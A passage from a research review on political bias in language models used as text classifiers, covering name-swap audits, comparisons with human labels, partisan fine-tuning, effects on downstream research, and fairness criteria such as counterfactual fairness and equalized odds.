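The gap between left and far-right politicians is clear for all seven models in English, French and Spanish (p < 0.0001), but less consistent in the other three languages. Mistral 7B shows no clear gap in Chinese or Arabic, Qwen 7B shows none in Arabic, and Llama 3 8B shows no significant bias against the far right in Arabic. GPT-4o-mini's published test results for Chinese are identical to its English ones, probably because of a copying error, so they can't count as separate evidence.

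All of these exceptions are small models. The larger Qwen and Llama models do show the gap in Arabic, and their labels generally favour the left more strongly than the smaller versions' labels do. Qwen 72B's labels were also more similar across languages than Qwen 7B's. One explanation is that larger models learn more of the associations in their training text. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, had a clearer political pattern in Arabic than the others. Its developers relied heavily on text translated from languages such as English, which may have carried the associations into Arabic.

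Scores didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right. Far-left politicians often scored below left and centre-left ones, and Mistral 7B rated them below even the centre-right in English, French and Spanish. In English, GPT-4o-mini rated right-wing politicians below far-right ones. Part of the pattern may therefore be a preference for moderate or mainstream politicians.

Scores for individuals also suggest that notoriety matters. On a scale where a negative label counts as −1 and a positive one as +1, some of the highest scores were only slightly above zero, such as 0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, and 0.13 for John F. Kennedy. The lowest were much further from zero, including −0.81 for Adolf Hitler, −0.34 for Joseph Stalin, −0.28 for Le Pen and −0.23 for Trump. A few infamous names don't explain the gap between left and right, though, because the statistical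 test uses only the order of the scores and gives no extra weight to one as extreme as Hitler's.

### A larger audit with clearer sentences

A politician's name, like a party name, can be fair evidence of what an ambiguous sentence means. A test for bias therefore needs sentences whose sentiment is clear without the name. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write roughly 4,000 such sentences about an unnamed politician. In one, financial disclosures revealed the politician's undisclosed business ties, which is a conflict of interest whoever the politician is.

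The researchers tested 984 politicians with 16 open-weight models, in English, Russian and Chinese. The models rated sentiment, the intent behind a policy, the severity of misconduct and the quality of leadership. For each sentence, the researchers divided the difference between a politician's score and the average for all the politicians by the standard deviation, so a result of zero means the politician received the average score.

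| Task | Groups compared | Average scores | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | Left, centre-left and centre / right and far right | +0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
| All four tasks | Women / men | +0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Policy intent | Far right / others | −0.131 / +0.017 | 0.73 |
| Leadership | Far right / others | +0.017 / −0.003 | 0.33 |

The effect sizes look large because each gap is measured against the small spread in politicians' average scores. The political gap is only 0.092 standard deviations for a typical sentence. A name would therefore rarely change a single sentence's label, but it could distort comparisons between groups over thousands of sentences.

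The gender gap is as large as the political gap but explains little of it. Women make up about 23% of the left, centre-left and centrist group and 13% of the right and far-right group. Given the gender gap, this difference in the share of women would produce a political gap of about 0.01, roughly a ninth of the actual one.

The results also depend on the task. The models were more likely to attribute far-right politicians' policies to populism or lobbying, but they rated the same politicians' leadership slightly above average. The models may associate far-right politicians with particular labels, such as "populism". A general bias against the far right would not predict the above-average leadership ratings.

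The new design addresses some doubts about the first experiment. The solved examples in its prompts used "X" in place of real names, and some prompts had no examples, yet Le Pen still had one of the lowest scores. The political pattern also appeared in all three languages and was again strongest in English. Larger models again had somewhat stronger biases, although this comparison combines politicians with countries and companies. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, had slightly weaker biases.

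Labels also tended to be less accurate for names with unusually high or low scores. For example, the F1 score for sentences about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was 0.03 below average, even though the models favoured him.

### Replacing the name

Elbouanani and colleagues also tested a remedy in their 2025 experiment. They had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that matched the person's gender, birth year and country, then repeated the experiment with the invented names. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The scores for individual names also moved much closer together, ranging from −0.06 to +0.04 for the invented names, compared with −0.81 to at least +0.14 for the real ones.

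Some differences remained between the invented names. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01. Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower, and three of the ten lowest-scoring names included "Vladimir". The invented names kept each politician's gender and country, so small gaps between political groups also remained. For example, women were more common among the left-wing politicians, and Russian names were more common among the far-left ones.

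A simpler remedy is to replace every name with the same placeholder, such as "X". The model then receives the same sentence whichever politician was named, so the label cannot depend on the name. Elbouanani and colleagues tried this in their 2026 audit and found no significant change in accuracy. Invented names are more useful when the model has to tell apart several people in a text.

Either method works only if the rest of the text doesn't identify the politician. In "US President X", the title reveals much of what the placeholder was supposed to hide. The sentences in both experiments were chosen or written to avoid such clues, but a researcher working with ordinary news articles would have to find and remove them.

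### A Polish emotion model trained on human ratings

Name effects also occur in models trained for one task. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a Polish model they had built. It is based on an older and smaller kind of language model and predicts how positive a text is on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained it on social media posts, mostly about politics, that 20 psychology students had rated. Its predictions matched human ratings well, with a correlation of 0.87.

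The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then in sentences. Some of the sentences were unrelated to politics, such as one about buying groceries. The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6. The next table shows how far each opposition party's politicians scored above those of United Right, the ruling right-wing coalition, adjusted for gender.

| Party | Position | Gap with original training data | Gap after removing texts that name the politicians |
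|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition | Centre | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Third Way | Centre-right | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Confederation | Right to far right | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| New Left | Left | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The estimates for individual parties are uncertain because the analysis covers only 22 politicians, two of them women. Taken together, the differences between parties are unlikely to be due to chance, and they also appear when the names are in sentences.

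Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the annotators' politics had shaped the model, so they sent them a two-question survey, which 15 of the 20 answered. All 15 supported the freedom of gay people to live as they choose, but they were evenly split on whether the government should reduce income differences. The Confederation had the highest estimate and the New Left the lowest of the opposition parties, whereas the annotators' progressive social views should have put the New Left highest and the Confederation lowest. Opposition to the government among the annotators fits this pattern better than a left-wing bias, but the survey had no question about the government.

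To test whether the training texts caused the gaps, the researchers removed the 459 that named any of the politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The gaps shrank for every party, by about three-quarters for Civic Coalition and the New Left. For names in political sentences, the party differences were no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that the texts naming politicians caused much of the effect. The remaining gaps may come from the underlying language model's original training text, or from indirect references, such as texts about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of one of the politicians.

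It is less clear whether the annotators or the texts caused the problem. Posts about the ruling party may have been more negative, in which case the model would have learned the same association from accurate ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues argue against this because the average rating of the texts naming a politician did not explain the party gaps. But biased ratings would have affected that average too, so the result counts against both explanations. The averages may also be too unreliable to settle the question, since half of the politicians appeared in about eight texts or fewer. Having people rate the same posts with the names hidden would separate the two explanations.

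### Mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine

Researchers can also swap the sides of a conflict. Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025), in *BIPOLAR*, wrote matching statements in which either Russia or Ukraine took the same action, such as threatening, cooperating or fighting. The statements covered 15 kinds of event, each with a positive and a negative version. Five models scored each statement's sentiment from 0 to 100.

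On average, all five models gave higher scores to the statements about Ukraine, whether the event was positive or negative. Llama 3 8B had the smallest differences between the two countries. Mistral 7B had the largest in total, about five times Llama's, and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell in between. The direction varied with the kind of event. In the positive version of the "fight" category, for example, the models tended to favour Russia.

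These differences are harder to call errors than those in the experiments with politicians, because Filip and colleagues asked for the sentiment of the whole text and the event, not for sentiment toward Russia or Ukraine. An attack by Russia and an attack by Ukraine have different histories and consequences, so a reader could reasonably rate one as worse than the other even when the wording is equally hostile. Asking whether each statement is favourable or unfavourable to the named country would be a clearer test.

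More recent results point in a similar direction, although they measure agreement instead of sentiment. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their stance on 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. But the posts made different claims, so the models may have been responding to what the politicians said rather than to their country.

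### Whether a name effect is a political bias

When swapping one real politician's name for another changes the label, the cause may be a difference in fame, offices held, country or news coverage rather than politics.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude from the experiment with invented names that political attributes are the main source of the bias. But an invented name removes the politician's fame, office, scandals and press coverage as well as their party. The large drop in the differences therefore shows that they came mostly from associations with real people, but it doesn't show which associations mattered.

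The table shows how far each study deals with the main alternatives.

| Alternative explanation | Elbouanani and colleagues, 2025 | Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026 | Plisiecki and colleagues | Filip and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fame | Not controlled; selects politicians often in the news | Not controlled; selects politicians often in the news | Not controlled; adjusts for public trust | Not controlled |
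| Office held | Not controlled | Not controlled | Cannot separate office from party | Does not apply to countries |
| Country | Partly; limits the number from each country | Partly; limits the number from each country | Controlled; all are Polish | Country is what the study compares |
| News coverage | Not controlled | Not controlled | Partly; adjusts for ratings of texts naming each politician | Not controlled |

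Differences in fame could affect the comparison between political groups. Both studies by Elbouanani and colleagues used the most frequently mentioned politicians from each country and political position, but took more from positions with few politicians, so those groups probably include less famous people. For little-known politicians, the name itself may affect the results more than who the person is. The 2026 audit found that the pairs of politicians with the most similar results often shared a first name, as Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Żalek of Poland do.

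Negative news coverage could explain some of the low scores. *You are grounded!* (2020) had early language models complete sentences about people identified only by a first name, and measured the sentiment of the results. Many of the names with the most negative results belonged to people in the news, mainly American politicians. "Bernie" was the most negative name for two versions of GPT-2, and "Donald" for a third. Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump are far apart politically, so ideology is unlikely to explain why both names scored badly. But coverage would explain the overall gap between left and right only if right-wing politicians received more negative coverage, which none of these studies measured.

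Holding office is hardest to rule out as an explanation in the Polish study, where the lowest-scoring party was also in government. In the international studies, both left- and right-wing politicians have held office, but the researchers didn't compare politicians with similar careers, or left with right within each country. If many of the far-right politicians came from countries whose names score poorly, country would account for part of the gap. The results for invented names suggest that this part is small, although a real politician's name may be more strongly associated with a country's government than an invented one.

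The evidence for a political effect is still fairly strong. The gap between left and right appears across many models and hundreds of politicians, so one person's scandals can't explain it. Party names also have an effect, even without a politician's name. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini was consistently less favourable to motions attributed to right-wing parties in three countries. However, individual scores don't follow ideology closely. In the 2026 audit, Silvio Berlusconi, the centre-right former prime minister of Italy, scored lower than Le Pen.

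How much the cause of the bias matters depends on how people use the labels. A researcher comparing the tone of news about left- and right-wing politicians would get a distorted result whether the bias came from ideology or from past news coverage. Counterfactual fairness, which requires a label to stay the same after such a swap, doesn't depend on the cause either. But the cause matters when claiming that a model prefers left-wing politics or deciding how to change its training.

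A better test of that claim would describe each invented politician once as left-wing and once as right-wing, with the same country, office and level of fame. If the right-wing version still got worse labels, the politician's own fame or press coverage could not be the reason. The test would not fully separate ideology from news coverage, because the model might still be relying on how the press usually covers right-wing politicians.

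## Comparisons with human labels when the prompt contains no political framing

Researchers measure the effect of a persona or party name as a change from the base condition, but the base condition may already have a political lean. If a model is too harsh on texts from the right, a persona that makes it more lenient toward them could bring its labels closer to the gold labels. To check for a lean, researchers give models an ordinary classification prompt, compare their labels with human labels, and see whether errors are more common for texts from one political side.

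### Ideology labels for news articles

In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared human and model labels for 9,830 articles from AllSides, an organisation that rates the political slant of US news. AllSides experts had labelled each article left, centre or right. Three models labelled the same articles: GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both now old, and a copy of GPT-4o-mini that Chatterjee had fine-tuned (trained further) on 2,000 expert-labelled examples.

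Chatterjee examined how strongly an article's sentiment toward a topic affects its ideology label. For example, a warmer tone toward Donald Trump might make a labeller more likely to call the article right-wing. Llama scored each article's sentiment toward its topics once, and Chatterjee used those scores in all four analyses, so only the ideology labels differed.

A simple correlation between sentiment and ideology could mislead, because some topics may attract both harsh coverage and right-wing outlets. Chatterjee therefore used double machine learning, which first removes whatever the choice of topics can predict:

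1. Code the labels as numbers: 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right.
2. Train one model to predict an article's label from its topic tags alone, and another to predict its sentiment scores from the same tags. Each prediction must come from a model that did not train on that article.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The remainders are the parts of the label and the sentiment that the topics do not explain.
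4. Fit a line that predicts the remaining label from the remaining sentiment. Its slope is the estimated effect.

For a single topic, with $\tilde{F}$ for the remaining sentiment and $\tilde{Y}$ for the remaining label, the slope is:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\sum \tilde{F}\,\tilde{Y}}{\sum \tilde{F}^2}$$

Suppose articles tagged "Donald Trump" and "immigration" have a predicted label of 1.2 and a predicted sentiment toward Trump of −0.3. An article with a label of 2 and a sentiment of +0.1 has remainders of +0.8 and +0.4, so it is further right and warmer toward Trump than predicted from its topics. Many such articles would give a positive slope.

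Chatterjee estimated the slopes for 20 topics together. The table shows how far the average label moves when sentiment toward a topic rises by one standard deviation. Positive numbers mean a move to the right.

| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.106 | +0.045 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.050 | +0.028 |
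| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.057 | −0.038 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.063 | −0.048 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.047 |
| Elections | −0.007 | −0.005 | +0.003 | −0.013 |

The first six topics have statistically significant effects for the experts and all three model set-ups. Joe Biden has a significant effect only for the model set-ups. "Elections" has none for any labeller, although it is the largest topic, with 1,709 articles. The effect depends on whether a topic is associated with one political side, and positive coverage of elections in general does not suggest either side.

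Trump is the only topic for which the untuned models come close to the two- to threefold inflation of effects that Chatterjee describes. GPT-4o-mini's effect for Trump is 2.0 times the experts', and Llama's is 2.5 times. For the other five significant topics, the ratios are between 1.1 and 1.5, and the models' uncertainty intervals overlap with the experts'. All the effects are small. One standard deviation of extra warmth toward Trump moves the experts' average label by about 4% of the distance from left to centre, and Llama's by about 11%.

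Part of Llama's excess may arise because Llama also produced the sentiment scores. If it misreads an article as hostile to Trump, it may give the article both a low sentiment score and a left-wing label, which strengthens the apparent link between the two. This can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result for Trump. Another possible explanation is that the experts gave less weight to tone because they relied on other evidence, such as what they knew about the outlet.

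The study tests ideology labels, so it is only indirect evidence about topic-level sentiment. It does show that the untuned models associate "favourable to Trump" with "right-wing" more strongly than the experts do. A model might also make the reverse inference and treat signs of a right-wing author as evidence of a favourable view of Trump, much as models did with party names on manifesto statements.

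### Two versions with opposite conclusions about fine-tuning

An earlier version of the study, published in the proceedings of a student workshop in July 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. Chatterjee analysed 1,265 articles for that version and grouped their topics into nine broader communities. The experts' labels showed no significant effects in any community, while the fine-tuned model's labels showed three. Chatterjee concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model a shortcut from sentiment to ideology that people don't use. In the larger version, fine-tuning brings the model's effects closer to the experts'.

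The larger analysis came later. According to the workshop paper, Chatterjee expanded the sample after submitting it, and the new results are not included. The later version is better evidence because it has almost eight times as many articles and the workshop results were fragile. With nine communities and four labellers, there were 36 tests, which would produce about two significant results by chance at the 5% level. The workshop paper found four, including one for the untuned GPT-4o-mini that the abstract omits.

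The three significant results for the fine-tuned model are also weak evidence of a shortcut. In foreign affairs and climate, its effect was −0.013 and the experts' was −0.014, which is almost the same size, although only the model's was statistically significant. The result for social issues was based on 22 articles. The clearest disagreement was on the Trump presidency, where the fine-tuned model rated more positive coverage as further right and the experts rated it as slightly further left. That community combined Trump with topics such as his impeachment and the January 6 attack, which makes its average sentiment hard to interpret. When a later analysis treated Trump as a separate topic, the experts also rated more positive coverage as further right.

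Fine-tuning also raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.72, but it helped only with enough examples. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on 300 examples cut macro-F1 from 0.52 to 0.25, whereas 1,000 examples raised it to 0.69. Despite its greater accuracy, the fine-tuned model labelled articles in the workshop sample further to the left than the experts did, as did Llama. The untuned GPT-4o-mini overused "centre".

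### Left- and right-leaning stances in three datasets

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested whether models classify left-leaning stances more accurately than right-leaning ones. They ran seven open models and GPT-3.5, all now old, with four kinds of prompt. Two of the three datasets contain tweets from around the 2016 US election, and the third, BASIL, contains news articles. The researchers sorted 4,105 human-labelled stances by political side, counting support for Clinton as left-leaning, for example, and opposition to legal abortion as right-leaning.

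The next table averages their published F1 scores over all the models and prompts.

| Dataset | Left-leaning stances | Right-leaning stances |
|---|---|---|
| BASIL (news articles) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| SemEval2016 (tweets on five topics) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Elections2016 (tweets on politicians) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Ng and colleagues contradict this table in their text, where they report the reverse direction for both sets of tweets. In either version, the direction differs between the two sets. If the models simply understood one side better, that side should have had the advantage in both sets, since both include tweets about Clinton from the same period. The finding therefore supports the researchers' conclusion that the differences lie mainly between datasets, with no significant differences between models or kinds of prompt.

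The gap in SemEval2016 may simply reflect how Ng and colleagues define the two sides. All 1,342 right-leaning tweets are "against" their target (atheism, Clinton, feminism, legal abortion or the claim that climate change is real), while all 639 left-leaning tweets are "for" theirs. A model that underuses the label "against" will therefore do badly on the right-leaning tweets, regardless of what it has learned about politics. Three models underused that label on the abortion tweets in *Two Wrongs, No Right*. Comparing tweets against Clinton with tweets against Trump would remove this problem, because the correct label would be "against" for both.

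Ng and colleagues also report a significant gap for every model, but this is less informative than it sounds because the test probably used the size of each gap and ignored its direction. Chance alone would make the average of these sizes greater than zero. Llama 2 13B's result, for example, was highly significant even though its average gap across the datasets was only 0.01.

One of the four prompts included an instruction to consider the political bias of the text before classifying its stance, but this did not reduce the gap. Calling Trump "Republican Candidate Donald Trump" in the prompt also left accuracy almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out a party effect, because a party cue could correct some labels and make an equal number of others wrong.

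### Dialect and reading difficulty

An author's style can also affect a stance label. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, compared posts in African American English with posts in standard American English, and easy texts with difficult ones. They identified dialect with a classifier and measured difficulty with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. Five older models labelled each post's stance, for or against, on politicians such as Biden and Trump or issues such as abortion and marijuana.

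The researchers measured the difference in recall between groups. If a model recognises 70% of the anti-Trump posts in one dialect and 60% of those in the other, the gap is 0.10. The next table shows the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction.

| Model | Gap by dialect | Gap by reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
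| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Dubreuil and colleagues highlight an association between African American English and opposition to Trump in their abstract, but report very little dialect bias in the body of the paper. The body's description fits the data better. They had only 339 posts in African American English, or about 56 for each combination of three politicians and two stances. With a recall of around 70%, chance alone would produce an average gap in recall of roughly 0.05. The association with opposition to Trump was small and came mainly from FLAN-T5.

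The evidence on reading difficulty is stronger. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simple texts than in complex ones. Mistral's recall for simple texts was up to 0.4 lower, but that figure is imprecise because the dataset has only about 180 posts against marijuana, and few of them are likely to be simple. On gay rights, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B labelled complex texts "against" too often. Some associations differed by model. Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 associated complex texts with support for Obama, while Falcon associated simple texts with it.

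Some of the gaps may reflect missing answers rather than misread tweets. Llama 3 8B did not answer "favour" or "against" for 61% of the tweets in the dialect dataset, and Mistral did not for 66% of the tweets in one of the two reading-difficulty datasets.

### Models trained further on partisan text

The studies above compare finished models, whose training data differ in many ways. An older experiment changed the training data directly. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on left- or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after removing text that a classifier judged hateful. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech, using the same labelled posts and settings, so the copies differed only in the partisan text they were trained on.

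Overall accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, hardly changed. It ranged from 88.3% to 88.8% across the four partisan copies. The scores for individual target groups varied more:

| Target group | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
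| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-trained models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-trained models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results clearly support the claim about minorities for Black and LGBTQ+ people, but support for the claim about dominant groups is less consistent, because the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score for men. Most differences are only one to three percentage points. The left-trained models were also stricter about false news stories from right-leaning outlets, and the right-trained models about those from left-leaning outlets.

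The experiment is good evidence that training on non-hateful political text can change which errors a classifier makes. Feng and colleagues also used the Political Compass Test to place their models politically, but later criticism of that test doesn't affect the hate-speech comparison, which depends only on the training text.

Later work has found similar patterns by other means. Removing texts that named politicians shrank the party gaps in Plisiecki and colleagues' Polish model, and political personas alone made some of Civelli and colleagues' larger models protect the persona's side. Debevc and colleagues found that modern prompted models also perform differently across target groups without any persona. On average, their models did better on posts about Christians than on posts about Black people, whereas three of Feng and colleagues' four partisan classifiers did the reverse. The two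 experiments used different measures and training, but the contrast suggests that how hard a group's posts are to classify depends partly on the classifier.

### When the political texts are also the hard ones

A model may make more mistakes on one side's texts because they are harder to label. They might contain more sarcasm or refer to events the model knows little about. The gold labels may also be less reliable for one side if annotators share a political outlook or misunderstand certain communities. In a comparison with human labels, all three problems produce the same result, a higher error rate on one side.

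*Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models often fail on the same texts that human annotators find difficult. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found relatively large biases when the target was legal abortion, the feminist movement, Trump or Clinton, and larger biases generally went with less accurate labels. The bias may cause the mistakes, or difficult texts may cause both, if models rely on associations with the target when a text is hard to understand.

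Comparing several labellers on the same texts holds the difficulty of the texts constant. Feng and colleagues' models differed only in their partisan training, so the difficulty of the posts can't explain why one copy did better on attacks on Christians and another on attacks on Black people. Chatterjee also compared labellers on the same texts, but those labellers differed in ability too, and a weaker model might rely on tone because it misses the other clues in an article. Accuracy doesn't fully account for the results, though, since Llama was slightly more accurate than the untuned GPT-4o-mini and still had the larger effect for Trump.

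Grouping texts by how much the annotators disagreed would show whether a political gap remains among the texts they mostly agreed on. If it does, ambiguity is a less likely cause, although those texts could still differ in other ways. Changing only the party or the name in a text is a more reliable way to isolate the effect of politics.

### The cost to research that uses model labels

For a researcher who uses a model to compare parties or outlets, the cause of an error matters less than whether it is equally common on both sides. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a party's texts is truly favourable to some policy. If the model's recall is $r$ and it wrongly labels a share $f$ of the other texts favourable, the share it reports is:

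$$m = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

The table applies this to two parties, with $f$ at 20% for both. The numbers are invented.

| True share favourable, party A / party B | Recall, A / B | Reported share, A / B | True gap (A − B) | Reported gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 56% / 44% | +20 | +12 |
| 50% / 50% | 80% / 70% | 50% / 45% | 0 | +5 |
| 50% / 55% | 80% / 70% | 50% / 47.5% | −5 | +2.5 |

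If the model's error rates are the same for both parties, its labels understate a real difference but get the direction right. If the rates differ, the labels can show a difference that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 100,000 texts per party, the standard error of the reported gap is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the false five-point gap in the second row would look almost certain to be real.

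A bias unrelated to politics can still distort a political comparison. A recall gap of 0.10 is within the range that Dubreuil and colleagues found for reading difficulty. If one party writes in a simpler style than another, or a researcher compares a tabloid with a broadsheet, errors related to style will appear as differences between the parties or outlets.

Research on cause and effect has a similar problem. A researcher who used Llama's labels to study how coverage of Trump affects an article's perceived slant would find an effect in the right direction but 2.5 times as large as the one the experts' labels give. Chatterjee argues that, on clearly partisan topics, model labels are reliable for the direction of an effect but not for its size.

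Checking a model once doesn't guarantee that it will work on new texts. Feng and colleagues used an existing stance classifier to read language models' answers to political statements, and it was 97% accurate on answers with a clear stance. When Faulborn and colleagues tried the same approach on their own data, the labels didn't match human ones well enough, so they labelled 1,320 answers to train a replacement.

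Using party membership in place of human labels creates a different problem. Griswold and colleagues tested this method on tweets by members of the US Congress, treating every tweet about a presidential candidate from the member's own party as favourable and every tweet about the opponent as unfavourable. The method produces thousands of training examples without hand-scoring, and models trained on them improved, though less than models trained on hand-scored tweets. But it labels a Republican's criticism of Trump as support. A classifier trained this way could learn to recognise a party's style of writing, and a researcher who used it to measure disagreement within parties would tend to underestimate it.

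If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the reported share by solving the earlier equation for the true one:

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

This requires people to label a random sample of texts for each party, because pooled error rates would hide any difference between the parties. The samples also need to be fairly large. With 100 truly favourable texts per party, if the observed recall is 80% for one party and 70% for the other, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it would not establish that the model treats the parties differently. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, so any political lean among the annotators carries over into the corrected shares.

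## Which fairness criteria apply to political differences in labels

A classifier that makes more mistakes on one party's texts distorts comparisons between parties. Whether it is also unfair to anyone depends on whom the mistakes harm.

### Who can be treated unfairly

Suppose a platform uses a model to remove hateful posts about political groups. If the model misses an attack on Republicans, it harms Republicans. If it removes a harmless post about them, it harms the author, who may support either party. Labels can also affect people who neither wrote the posts nor are mentioned in them. For example, a government department that measures support for a policy by counting favourable posts may act on a biased count.

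An auditor has to decide whose interests to protect, because a change that helps some people can hurt others. For example, Gemma 27B's tendency to flag posts about LGBTQ+ people protects them well from attacks but badly hurts people who write harmless posts about them, many of whom are presumably LGBTQ+ themselves.

If a model labels motions on voter ID less accurately than motions on endangered species, the gap becomes unfair only when a decision based on the labels puts a group of people at a disadvantage. For example, a platform might show posts to fewer readers if a model labels them negative toward same-sex marriage or immigration. If the model often mistakes neutral posts on immigration for negative ones, people who write about immigration lose readers, and immigrants probably write about it more than most. If it makes this mistake mainly when posts use conservative vocabulary, conservatives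 lose readers even when they have written nothing against immigrants.

To show that a gap between topics is unfair, an auditor needs to know who writes the posts and what happens to those posts after labelling. The same gap in a chart of news coverage might mislead readers without disadvantaging any particular group.

### Three criteria

In the formulas below, $\hat{y}=1$ means that the model gives a particular label, such as "hateful", and $y=1$ means that the gold label is that label. $G$ is either the target group or the author's group.

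**Counterfactual fairness** requires a model to treat a text the same way after someone swaps the group it mentions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a model that put the chance that "Some people are gay" is toxic at 98%, compared with 2% for "Some people are straight". Their criterion is:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \text{ in } \Phi(x)$$

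Here $f(x)$ is the model's probability for the label, $\Phi(x)$ is the set of versions of the text with the group's name swapped, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The average difference over a dataset is the counterfactual gap. The experiments that swapped politicians' names tested a political form of this criterion.

**Equal error rates** require the model to be equally good at finding true cases in both groups, and equally unlikely to raise false alarms:

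$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,G=A)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,G=B)$$
$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=0,G=A)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=0,G=B)$$

The first line compares recall, and the second compares false-positive rates. Researchers call the pair "equality of odds".

**Equal label rates**, or "demographic parity", require the model to give the label equally often in both groups, whether or not the label is correct:

$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid G=B)$$

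This criterion is easy to check because it needs no gold labels, but it can penalise an accurate model. If 30% of posts about one party and 10% of posts about another are hateful, a perfect classifier fails this criterion. It works better when the texts match, as when an experimenter writes the same sentences about both parties.

A model can meet one criterion and fail another. As Garg and colleagues point out, a model might label every real text correctly because two groups appear in different contexts, but mislabel texts when someone swaps the groups' names. A model could also give the same labels after the swap and still make more mistakes on real texts about one of the groups.

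Their experiment shows such a conflict. They trained small toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tried several remedies, including replacing every identity term with one placeholder and penalizing the model during training for scoring a comment differently when its identity term was swapped. The table shows the differences between identity groups for the original model and these two remedies.

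| Model | Counterfactual gap, non-toxic comments | Gap in false-positive rates | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Strong training penalty | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Both remedies nearly or completely removed the counterfactual gap and halved the gap in false-positive rates, but they widened the gap in recall. Overall AUC hardly changed. These classifiers are much older and simpler than current language models, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to today's systems.

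A model can also treat two sentences equally and label both incorrectly. With the placeholder, the model gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% chance of being toxic, so with a cutoff of 50% it would have wrongly labeled both as toxic.

The remedies also worked much better for the identity terms used in training than for new ones. On 12 new terms, the counterfactual gap was 0.091 for the original model, 0.090 with the placeholder and 0.076 with the strong penalty. A list of politicians' names would have the same weakness, since new politicians keep appearing.

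### The flip rate

For $n$ items, each with an original version $x_i$ and a version $x_i'$ that differs in one feature of the text or prompt, the flip rate is:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i)\neq\hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate measures changes in the label, while the counterfactual gap measures changes in probability, so the two can disagree. A name swap that raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label, but one that raises it from 0.55 to 0.95 does not.

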